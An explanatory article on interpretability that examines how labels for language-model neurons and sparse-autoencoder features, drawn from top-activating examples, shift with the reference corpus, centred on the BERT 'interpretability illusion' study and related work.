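# How labels for neurons and features depend on the text corpus used to find their top-activating examples

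## What is a label based on top-activating examples?

A label based on top-activating examples is a short name, such as "watermelon" or "Arabic script", for one part of a neural network. To find the name, researchers run a large collection of texts through the network, pick out the texts on which that part is most active, and write down what those texts have in common. These labels are common in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, because a modern network has far more parts than anyone could study one at a time.

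### Neurons, directions and features

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the old ones. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, define a neuron as one position in a particular list, the one in the middle of a layer's feed-forward network. If h is the list of numbers that arrives there and w is the neuron's own list of weights, the neuron computes

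a = f(h · w)

where f is a simple non-linear function. The number a is the neuron's activation for that token, and the neuron fires when a is above zero.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. A common explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a blend of several neurons. Such a blend is a direction, defined by a list of weights with one weight per neuron. Its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

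A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that finds useful directions automatically. It takes the list of activations x from one place in the model and rebuilds it as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is a number that is never negative. In Bricken and colleagues' version, training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the f(x) terms, so nearly all of these terms are zero for any one token. Each direction, together with its number, is a feature, and the number is the feature's activation. Their model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and the autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features.

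Neurons, directions and features all yield one number per input, and "unit" is a convenient word for any of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses it this way.

Names for units have practical uses. Bricken and colleagues hoped that interpretable features would let researchers monitor a model for a specific feature, or change the model's behaviour by turning features up and down. Both uses require knowing which feature is which. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of autoencoders and similar tools for the company's Gemma 3 language models, includes a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, imagines a researcher who finds a feature labelled "deception", takes it to track deception, and relies on it to watch for dangerous behaviour. A wrong or incomplete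 label would mislead that researcher without any warning.

### From a corpus to a label

The basic procedure is the same for a neuron and for an SAE feature.

1. Choose a reference corpus, which is the collection of texts to search, and cut it into pieces of manageable length.
2. Run every piece through the model and record the unit's activation at each token.
3. Score each piece, usually by the unit's highest activation anywhere in it, and sort the pieces by score.
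4. Keep the top k pieces. These are the top-activating examples, and k is often as small as 10.
5. Cut a short stretch of text around the token with the highest activation and show these stretches to the explainer, the person or language model who will write the label.
6. The explainer looks for what the examples share and puts it in a phrase.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) includes a simple example. The texts that activate one feature mention a Densuke watermelon that should sell for $600, a declaration that made the watermelon Oklahoma's state vegetable, and someone who ate 9.1 pounds of watermelon in one sitting. The texts have only watermelon in common, so the obvious label is "watermelon".

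Most units are harder to label than this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) shows a feature that fires in phrases such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer, a language model, labeled it as marking prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return, a reversal or a shift in position, state or context. The label "going back" also fits these phrases. Only the first label implies that the feature should fire on a sentence about someone walking forward, and the examples alone do not show which label is right.

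### What the label depends on

A label depends on five things: the unit, the corpus, the number and choice of examples, the length of text shown, and the explainer. The researcher chooses the last four, so two researchers can give the same neuron different labels. With SAE features, even the unit depends partly on someone's choices. Tian and colleagues point out that a neuron is part of the model, while an SAE feature is a learned approximation of what the model does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) notes that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features.

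There is no standard corpus. The studies that Feldhus and Kopf tabulate used general web text, logs of chatbot conversations and, in one case, physics papers. The table lists one study's source as "unspecified". The choice of corpus affects whether a unit has any examples at all. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of mostly web text, for examples that activated the features of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired, so they had no examples on which to base a label. When they switched to the Pile, another large text collection that is closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 1%.

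The choice of examples affects how narrow or broad the label is. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the top examples tends to write a short, specific label that fits those examples but misses much of what else activates the feature. Examples drawn evenly from every level of activation can instead lead to a label so broad that it means little. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 examples per feature. For each feature, Tian and colleagues used the top 10 examples plus 5 drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.

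Excerpt length matters because a unit may respond to something well before the token on which it fires. Paulo and colleagues showed 32 tokens per example and expected poor descriptions of features that depend on longer context. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, a labelling method from a public directory of units, shows 24. Tian and colleagues kept 10 tokens on either side of the activating one and found that many features no longer fired on their own shortened examples. They therefore studied only features that had at least 15 examples to begin with and still fired on at least 90% of them after shortening. Together, these conditions removed 35% of features on average from smaller autoencoders and 79% from one with about a million features. An explainer seems unlikely to label a feature correctly from excerpts that no longer activate it.

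The explainer's part is easy to see on the directory's own pages. One Gemma 3 feature on Neuronpedia has three labels:

- "proper nouns and named entities across multiple languages and domains"
- "technical and procedural descriptions related to network communication"
- "Slavic patronymics like 'ovich'"

The first two labels come from the same labelling method with different language models as explainers. A patronymic is a kind of proper noun, but network communication is unrelated to either. Labels also depend on the instructions given to the explainer. For another Gemma 3 unit, Neuronpedia lists three labels from one explainer, Claude Haiku 4.5, used with three methods: "Oak", "words starting with O" and a longer phrase about proper nouns and place names.

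Some of these methods show the explainer more than the activating text. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a unit that an older method had labelled "citation numbers". The new method also listed the token right after each activation peak, which the older method had left out. That token was always "8", and the explainer produced a better label, "say 8".

Labels for the same unit sometimes agree. On Neuronpedia, a feature of the earlier Gemma 2 model has labels from three different explainers, and all three amount to the word "label". When a unit responds to a single word, the choices above have little effect on its label.

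### Recall and precision

A label can fail by covering too little or by covering too much, and it takes two numbers to tell these apart. Recall is the share of the inputs that activate the unit which the label describes. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the label on which the unit fires:

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the unit) / (all inputs that activate the unit)

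precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the unit) / (all inputs that fit the label)

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corpus of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron fires only on the dogs and the cat. Four candidate labels score as follows.

| Label | Pictures that fit | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
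| dog | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 |
| cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |
| pet | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| animal | 6 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Precision doesn't reveal that the labels "dog" and "cat" are too narrow, and recall doesn't reveal that "animal" is too broad. Top-activating examples alone can't rule out "animal" either, because the top three pictures are two dogs and a cat, which all fit that label. The evidence against it is in the pictures that don't activate the neuron.

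Recall and precision also depend on the corpus. Without the cat picture, "dog" would score 1 on both, the same as "pet". The neuron would be unchanged, but nobody could tell from the remaining five pictures that "dog" is too narrow.

Scores for real units are rarely this neat. Bricken and colleagues labelled one feature "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the label's overall recall was 81%. Recall was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. Top-activating examples come from the strongest activations, where recall is highest. The label's precision was also imperfect, because the feature did not fire on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), where a different feature fired instead.

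SAE researchers often use other words for these two quantities. Bricken and colleagues call recall "specificity" and precision "sensitivity". Tian and colleagues also use "sensitivity" for how reliably a feature fires on texts that resemble its activating examples, which corresponds to precision here. This can be confusing because in ordinary statistics "sensitivity" is another word for recall. SAE researchers treat the feature as a detector and ask how much of the concept it detects. The definitions above instead treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires, which swaps precision and recall.

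### From image networks to public directories

The practice developed in research on networks that process images. In one common test, which Oikarinen and colleagues trace to Zhou and colleagues in 2015, people look at the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether a proposed description fits them. In their 2017 project Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues compared neurons' activations with a set of images in which the concepts were already marked.

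Researchers then applied the idea to text. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) describes early work in which researchers retrieved the inputs that most strongly activated parts of a language model's feed-forward layers and asked people to look for patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues raised doubts about the method as early as 2021, when they reported that one neuron in the language model BERT received three different labels from different corpora.

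Reading examples by hand limited how many units people could label. That limit largely disappeared in 2023, when OpenAI had its model GPT-4 write the labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to Feldhus and Kopf, that project included 307,200 neurons. Anthropic later extracted millions of features from its Claude 3 Sonnet model, including features for San Francisco, lithium and immunology. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their pipeline could label a million features for about $200.

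Many readers now find such labels on Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin. Users can search 50 million units by the meaning of their labels, or run a new text through a model to see which units respond. The site also hosts the interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 and provides machine-written labels for its features. Karne tested some of these labels, written by Claude Sonnet and by Gemini Flash Lite, the site's default model for writing labels.

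Neuronpedia uses different corpora for different models. For the Gemma 2 feature that fires on "label", the page lists 36,864 texts of 128 tokens each from the Pile, or about 4.7 million tokens. The pages for the chat version of Gemma 3 list 238,145 texts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, from two collections of chatbot conversations. A visitor who compares a Gemma 2 label with a Gemma 3 label is therefore comparing two corpora as well as two models. The pages state the corpus, but visitors see the label first, and the label is often untested. For example, one Gemma 3 feature has the label "McC, McL, McG, McK names" with the note "No Scores" beside it.

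## What did the BERT experiment find?

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs mean, those from Wikipedia described events with dates, and those from novels described characters handling objects. Each corpus suggests a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels have nothing obvious in common.

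The researchers called this an interpretability illusion, in which a neuron seems to encode one simple concept but actually encodes something far more complex. They attributed it to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and the narrow range of text in common corpora.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used BERT-base, which has 12 layers and computes 768 numbers for every token in each layer. BERT also places a special marker in front of each input and computes 768 numbers for the marker too. These numbers can draw on the whole sentence, so they can serve as a summary of it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded the marker's numbers in the last layer for 624,712 sentences from four corpora:

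- questions that people asked on Quora
- QNLI, a dataset that pairs questions with text from Wikipedia
- Wikipedia itself
- a collection of novels

In this study, a neuron is one of those 768 numbers, so it has one activation per sentence, not one per token. It is a different kind of unit from the feed-forward neurons described earlier.

For each neuron they studied, the researchers ranked the sentences of a corpus by activation and kept the top ten. They did the same for random directions, which combine all 768 numbers using random weights. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. As a further control, the researchers picked sets of ten sentences at random.

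Two annotators then read each set and looked for a pattern, which Vijayakumar describes as a single property that the sentences share, such as length or similar wording. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a set was top-activating or random. This matters because people who expect a pattern may well see one.

### What the annotators saw

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets with a pattern |
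|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest activation of a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

The 14% is an estimate of how often annotators find a pattern by coincidence. Because it is low, the patterns in the other sets are mostly real, which means that sentences that strongly activate the same neuron usually have something in common.

When the researchers compared the four corpora, they found that a neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across them. A neuron with one stable meaning would show one pattern, and the maximum is four if each corpus produces one. Neuron 221 showed at least three.

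### Why the random directions matter

The top sentences for the random directions showed patterns as often as those for the neurons did. Nobody chose these directions to encode anything, and there are infinitely many of them, so most can't each have a concept of their own. This undermines the usual conclusion that a neuron encodes whatever pattern appears in its top sentences.

This control shows that ranking sentences along almost any direction brings similar sentences together at the top. A researcher should therefore expect a coherent set of ten sentences even from a random direction, so finding one for a particular neuron can't show that the neuron is any different. Without the control, the contrast between 80% and 14% would have looked like good evidence that BERT's neurons encode concepts.

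BERT may store its concepts as blends of neurons, in which case a neuron and a random direction would each pick up bits of several real concepts. The labels would still be unreliable, because ten top sentences would look much the same for a direction that the model uses and one that it doesn't. Random directions are also subject to the illusion, since Bolukbasi and colleagues report it for linear combinations of activations.

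According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that individual neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

The comparison is also useful for other units, such as SAE features. If a feature's top examples are no more coherent than those of a random direction in the same model, their coherence is not evidence for the feature.

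### How many neurons were there?

The 80% figure comes from a small sample, probably 25 sets of sentences. The paper gives the number of neurons as 25, which could also mean that the annotators saw 25 neurons in each of four corpora, making 100 sets. But the counts for the individual corpora (5 for Quora, 8 for QNLI, 6 for Wikipedia and 6 for the novels) add up to 25. If no neuron appears twice in the same corpus, the 25 sets came from between 8 and 25 of the 768 neurons.

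With 25 sets, an observed share of 80% is compatible with a true share from about 60% to 90%. The difference between 80% for neurons and 82% for random directions could therefore easily be due to chance. Both figures are much too far from 14% for chance to be a likely explanation.

The average of 2.5 patterns is harder to assess because the paper does not state how many neurons were averaged. According to Vijayakumar, the researchers kept a set of neurons constant while changing the dataset, which would give every corpus the same number of neurons. The counts are uneven, so the comparison across corpora may have used a different sample. If the average came from the same 25 sets, at most five neurons could have appeared in all four corpora, because only five sets came from Quora.

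Neuron 221 shows that a label can change completely with the corpus. It is much less certain how often this happens, even within BERT's last layer.

### Does the result apply to other units?

The formal experiment covered one model, one layer and one token position. The researchers also checked layers 2 and 7 informally and saw similar results.

The kind of unit may matter more than the layer. In the middle of a feed-forward network, a non-linear function acts on each number separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Softmax Linear Units* that the lists of numbers passed between layers lack this property. In principle, one could rotate such a list and adjust the weights on either side so that the model's output stays the same. A single number in the list should therefore be no more meaningful than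 a random direction.

BERT's last-layer output seems to be a list of this kind, so theory would predict roughly what the annotators found. But the theory isn't exact. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that the individual numbers are special in real models, and they provisionally attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm. Even so, the similar results for neurons and random directions are weaker evidence about feed-forward neurons than about the units that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. They are weaker evidence still about SAE features, because training selects those features' directions.

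The 80% is also not the share of neurons that people can understand. Elhage and colleagues reported that in blinded tests on ordinary language models, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for only 35% of feed-forward neurons. The two studies examined different models and units, but they also used different standards. Explaining when a neuron activates is more demanding than finding a property that ten sentences share.

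Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tested 924 randomly sampled neurons from all 12 layers of BERT-base without using a text corpus. They measured each neuron at the position of an ordinary word instead of the marker. They started from a random input and adjusted it step by step to raise the neuron's activation as far as possible, then checked whether the final input resembled the model's representation of any real word.

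The artificial inputs rarely resembled real words. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, while "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. The three words closest to the artificial input for neuron 225 in the last layer were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". On average, the artificial inputs activated the neurons more than 30 times as strongly as the single word that activated them most.

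That last comparison needs some caution because the artificial inputs lie in a region of the input space that contains no words, so a model processing real text would never receive them. The study also used single words, so it can't rule out neurons that respond to a phrase or the topic of a sentence. It supports the view that individual BERT neurons don't have simple meanings, and extends that view to other layers, but it doesn't test whether the neurons' labels change with the corpus.

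### One neuron with several meanings, or none of them?

Later researchers have interpreted the result in two ways. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting labels to subtle polysemanticity. On this reading, neuron 221 responds to all of song meanings, dated events and the handling of objects, so each label is correct but incomplete, and a researcher could combine the three labels into a complete one.

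Baeumel and colleagues take the BERT study to show that none of the concepts found in the individual datasets reflects what a neuron encodes. If so, combining the labels would not help, because a fifth corpus could produce another one. This interpretation is closer to what Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote, and it fits the random directions better, because a random blend of 768 numbers is unlikely to represent a short list of concepts. But the top ten sentences from each corpus can't show whether it is correct for any particular neuron. For neuron 221, for example, researchers would need to test whether it responds to song meanings in general, including in novels and encyclopedia articles.

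### The apparent conflict with knowledge neurons

Another study of BERT from the same month, April 2021, seemed to conflict with this finding. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) reported in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few feed-forward neurons express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

To find neurons linked to a fact, the researchers gave BERT sentences with the answer missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They estimated each neuron's contribution by raising its activation from zero to its real value in 20 steps and adding up the estimated effect of each step on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that contributed strongly across many wordings of the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling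 their activations raised it by 31%.

Dai and colleagues then tried the neurons on new text from the web:

| Web text | Average activation |
|---|---|
| Names both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out | 0.485 |
| Names only the subject, with random words blanked out | 0.019 |
| Random text | −0.018 |

For the two neurons linked to Dublin, one of the highest-ranked texts was "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland". The lowest-ranked text also named Dublin and Ireland, but was about enjoying a visit. These neurons seemed to keep their meaning in a corpus that was not used to find them.

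The results are compatible, partly because the two groups chose their neurons differently. Dai and colleagues picked the handful of BERT-base's 36,864 feed-forward neurons that mattered most for each fact. A few specialised neurons can exist in a model where most neurons have no simple meaning. In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *Knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, one commenter ranked this as the most plausible explanation, followed by differences in the datasets, the method of finding neurons and the choice of layer, in that order.

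The web test was also narrower than a search through a whole corpus. For each fact, Dai and colleagues collected at most ten texts that named both the subject and the answer, and took the top-ranked examples from those. One participant in the discussion found it unsurprising that, among texts naming both a country and its capital, those that also contain the word "capital" rank highest, and saw no evidence ruling out that the neurons do many other things as well.

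The low average for random text only partly resolves this objection. If a Dublin neuron also had an activation of 5 on one random text in every 500, for some unrelated reason, its average would rise by just 0.01. Yet in a large corpus with few mentions of Dublin, those texts would be the top-activating examples, and the neuron would get a different label.

### Do next-token neurons escape the problem?

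Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argued that their own method may avoid the illusion. They studied next-token neurons, which help a model to predict one particular token, such as "as" or "only". To find them, they compared each feed-forward neuron's output weights w with the model's embedding e of every token t in its vocabulary, and took the best match:

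s = max over t of (w · eₜ)

In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, they kept the 40 neurons with the highest scores in each of the last five layers.

Neo and colleagues expected such neurons to behave more consistently than the general neurons in the BERT study. Their method of finding these neurons is another reason to expect consistency, because the formula uses only the model's weights, so the token assigned to a neuron can't change with the corpus.

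The next step depended on the corpus, unlike identifying each neuron's token. The researchers ran 10,000 texts from the Pile through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They used these texts to explain when particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens, switch the neuron on. For example, one head activated the "as" neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as".

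The top-activating texts came from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, including code, books and academic writing. Of the 50 sets of top-activating texts, none came from a single dataset, and 46 drew on three or more. A pattern that appears in several kinds of text is less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

Even with a mixed corpus, the top examples may not show everything a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds slightly more strongly to songs than to dates, songs may fill all the top places even when the corpus contains plenty of dates. Neo and colleagues acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, and that they had studied only the highest activations. They also didn't compare separate corpora, the test that revealed the illusion in neuron 221.

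Nobody appears to have repeated the BERT experiment on another model by having people look for patterns in the same units across several corpora. In the closest later work, van der Ben and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features from two newer models across four corpora, but they measured how label scores changed, not how many distinct patterns people saw.

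## Why does the label change when the corpus changes?

Whether a text ranks among a unit's top-activating examples depends on what else is in the corpus. Text that activates the unit only moderately can fill the top 20 if the corpus contains nothing stronger, then drop out when someone adds text that activates the unit more strongly, even though the unit itself hasn't changed.

### The arithmetic of top examples

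Suppose that each token in a corpus expresses at most one concept, and that only these tokens activate the unit. Let p(c) be the share of tokens that express concept c, and let P(a > t | c) be the chance that such a token gives the unit an activation a above some threshold t. Among all the tokens above the threshold,

share of c = p(c) · P(a > t | c) / [the same product, summed over all concepts]

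The corpus determines p(c), and the unit largely determines the other factor. Taking the top k examples is the same as setting the activation threshold t so high that only k tokens exceed it, so a larger corpus means a higher threshold.

Suppose a unit responds strongly to concept A, which accounts for one token in a million, and more weakly to concept B, which accounts for one token in a thousand. The activations for each concept are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 10 for A and 5 for B. The top 20 tokens then depend on how much text the researcher searches.

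| Tokens searched | Expected A tokens | Expected B tokens | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 | All B about 90% of the time |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | About 1 A and 19 B |
| 10 million | 10 | 10,000 | About 10 A and 10 B |
| 100 million | 100 | 100,000 | All A |

An explainer would label the unit "B" in the smallest corpus and "A" in the largest, and might call it polysemantic in between. The formula shows where the change happens:

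| Activation above | Share of tokens that are A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 4% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 9 | 96% |

B tokens are 1,000 times as common as A tokens. An A token is about 720 times as likely as a B token to exceed 8, so B tokens still somewhat outnumber A tokens above 8. But an A token is about 27,000 times as likely to exceed 9, so A tokens outnumber B tokens above 9.

More text doesn't necessarily produce a better label here. In the largest corpus, the label "A" fits all top 20 examples and has perfect precision, because every A token makes the unit fire. But its recall is 0.1%, because the other 99.9% of firings are on B. The label "B", from a corpus a thousandth of the size, has a recall of 99.9%.

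A small specialist corpus can have the same effect as a huge general one. If A were a beekeeping term, it might make up one in every 1,000 tokens on a beekeeping forum. A sample of 100,000 tokens from the forum would then contain about 100 A tokens, as many as 100 million tokens of general text, and the top 20 examples would again all be A.

Even two random samples from one corpus can differ. In the 10-million-token case, one sample might easily contain 7 A tokens and another 13. Such chance variation may partly explain why van der Ben and colleagues found unstable label scores even between the Pile and C4, two general collections whose subject matter is too similar to explain the differences.

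### Do real neurons behave like this?

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the assumptions in the example in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They ran texts with known categories, such as sports, business and technology news, through several language models and recorded each neuron's activations separately for each category. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the activations for a category were close to normally distributed in at least 91% of neurons on every dataset. In the neurons most strongly associated with a category, the activations for different categories tended to have different means and overlapped little.

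However, this test barely examines the extreme upper end of a distribution, where top examples come from. Haider and colleagues counted a distribution as normal if its cumulative curve stayed within 10 percentage points of the ideal one. The outcome of the worked example depends on the highest 0.1% of B's activations, and a large departure from normal there would easily pass the test. Haider and colleagues also report an average kurtosis of 3.2 to 4.0. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and a normal distribution has a value of 3, so real activations seem to reach extreme values somewhat more often than normal ones would.

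Because only the highest activations are selected, the top examples can come mostly from a concept with variable activations rather than one with consistently strong activations. If B's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, about 18 of the top 20 examples in the 100-million-token corpus would be B, even though A's average activation would still be twice as high.

A neuron's top-activating examples can be unrepresentative of its concept. For one neuron that Haider and colleagues associate with science and technology, articles with average activations were about topics such as microprocessors. Articles near the top of the range mixed technology with business, including one about subscription plans for wireless internet.

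### Each corpus has its own extremes

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues say the labels change because corpora differ, BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, and people see patterns that aren't there.

BERT represents a sentence as 768 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in what is called the embedding space. Each neuron or random direction corresponds to a line through this space, and its top-activating sentences are the ones farthest along that line. If two corpora occupy separate regions of the space, the farthest sentences in one may have nothing in common with the farthest in the other.

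To test whether the regions were separate, the researchers trained a linear classifier to identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 numbers. This simple model, which divides the space with flat boundaries, was highly accurate. A two-dimensional map of the sentences also showed a distinct cluster for each corpus.

This explanation needs fewer assumptions than the worked example above, which assumed a unit that responds to two real concepts, each with its own frequency. If the corpora occupy separate regions of activation space, their top sentences would differ even for a direction that represents no concept, because some sentences in each corpus will always lie farthest along any given direction.

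Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from each pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, which they took as a sign that unrelated sentences can activate a neuron about equally strongly. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than all ten from the other. If those two corpora were merged, the top ten would include only sentences from the corpus with higher activations, and the label based on the other corpus would disappear.

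### Similar sentences reach the top together

Separate regions explain only why the patterns differ between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns themselves to local semantic coherence, meaning that sentences close together in the embedding space tend to have similar meanings.

A short piece of geometry shows why this matters. Let x and y be two sentences' lists of numbers and v a direction of length 1. The sentences' activations are x · v and y · v, and

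|x · v − y · v| ≤ ‖x − y‖

Two sentences' activations on a neuron or direction can't differ by more than the distance between the sentences. Two questions about song lyrics that lie close together will therefore have similar activations on every neuron and every random direction. If one ranks near the top, the other probably does too. This would explain why random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did.

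To test the idea, the researchers found each top sentence's ten nearest neighbours in the full space. They then compared the similarities between top sentences and their neighbours with the similarities among the top sentences themselves. If the top sentences form a tight cluster, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The locality score measures how much their histograms overlap, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

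The average score was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004). Directions with a pattern had the higher average in all four corpora, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only for Quora and the novels.

The researchers concluded that the patterns come primarily from local geometry. This conclusion seems stronger than the scores justify, because 0.026 is close to zero. Most top sentences were evidently much less similar to one another than to their nearest neighbours. The comparison group was also small, since only 3 of the 58 sets of top sentences showed no pattern to either annotator, and the annotators disagreed about 8 more. The test supports local coherence as one source of patterns but doesn't establish how much it contributes.

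Experiments on untrained networks provide separate evidence that a unit's examples can be coherent even when the network hasn't learned a concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In the larger models, labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as labels for features of the trained models. Scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

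Apparently, a random network still carries enough information about which word it received to produce features that fire on one particular word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks fired mainly on one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model and got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

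### A few unusual sentences fill many of the top places

Some Quora sentences were among the ten top-activating examples for dozens of neurons. A question about a line in a Dr. Dre song appeared most often, in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. A request for songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher appeared for 40, and a question about the inspiration for the TV show *Skins* for 32. These three sentences also had the highest average distance from all other Quora sentences. The most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places.

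A sentence far from the rest has to be extreme along some directions, so it will rank highly for many neurons at once. As a result, annotators kept seeing the same kinds of material. Several neurons had top sentences with nested quotation marks, and others had movie plots or equations. The label "song meanings" for neuron 221 may be partly a result of this, since questions about songs were among Quora's most unusual sentences. If so, the label reflects the contents of Quora more than what the neuron responds to.

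Outliers aren't the whole explanation, though. The 7,680 top-ten places contained 4,551 different sentences, most of which appeared only once or twice. Bolukbasi and colleagues also report that the illusion persisted when they removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences. It didn't depend on some sentences having larger numbers overall, since rescaling every sentence's list of numbers to the same overall magnitude left the top sentences mostly unchanged.

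### People see patterns that aren't there

A set counted as having a pattern if three of its ten sentences shared a property, which is a fairly loose standard. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, but at least one annotator did in 52%. A researcher working alone might therefore see a pattern in random sentences much more often than 14% of the time.

The six annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they recorded. One recorded 23 in 40 sets (0.58 per set), while another recorded 40 in 25 sets (1.6 per set). They did not all read the same sets, so part of this difference may come from the sentences.

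Of the three causes, annotator error probably explains the least, because a tendency to see patterns would have affected the random sets just as much. The patterns in top-activating sentences were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with 5.1 for random sets. Neuron 221's patterns are also obvious, since its top Quora sentences are about songs and its top Wikipedia sentences begin with dates. Error is more likely to matter for vague labels such as "science" or "geography", which could fit many sets of ten sentences.

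### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

These results led Bolukbasi and colleagues to distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept, such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any point in the embedding space and moving in that direction, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one corpus occupies. Elsewhere, moving in that direction doesn't lead to more mathematics.
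- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

Only a global concept justifies applying a label to all text, while a dataset-level concept justifies applying it to one corpus. A local concept can put a coherent set of sentences at the top of a ranking by accident.

To look for the first two kinds, the researchers used words as stand-ins for concepts. They chose 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in each corpus. For each neuron, they split each corpus's sentences into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted each token in each group. A token passed the test if its count rose at every step or fell at every step. For example, "quick" became steadily rarer in Quora sentences as the activation of neuron 275 increased.

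| Corpora in which the pair had to pass | Share of neuron and token pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 23–30% |
| All four | 1.9% |

The 1.9% of neuron-token pairs that passed in all four corpora is far more than chance should produce. Five counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, two of which pass the test, so a token with no relation to the neuron would pass in one corpus with probability 2/120, or 1.7%, and in all four with probability (1/60)⁴, or about 1 in 13 million. With 768 neurons there are about 700,000 pairs, so chance should produce none, whereas 1.9% is about 13,000. The 1.7% applies to a single corpus, so its closeness to 1.9% is not evidence that no global concepts exist.

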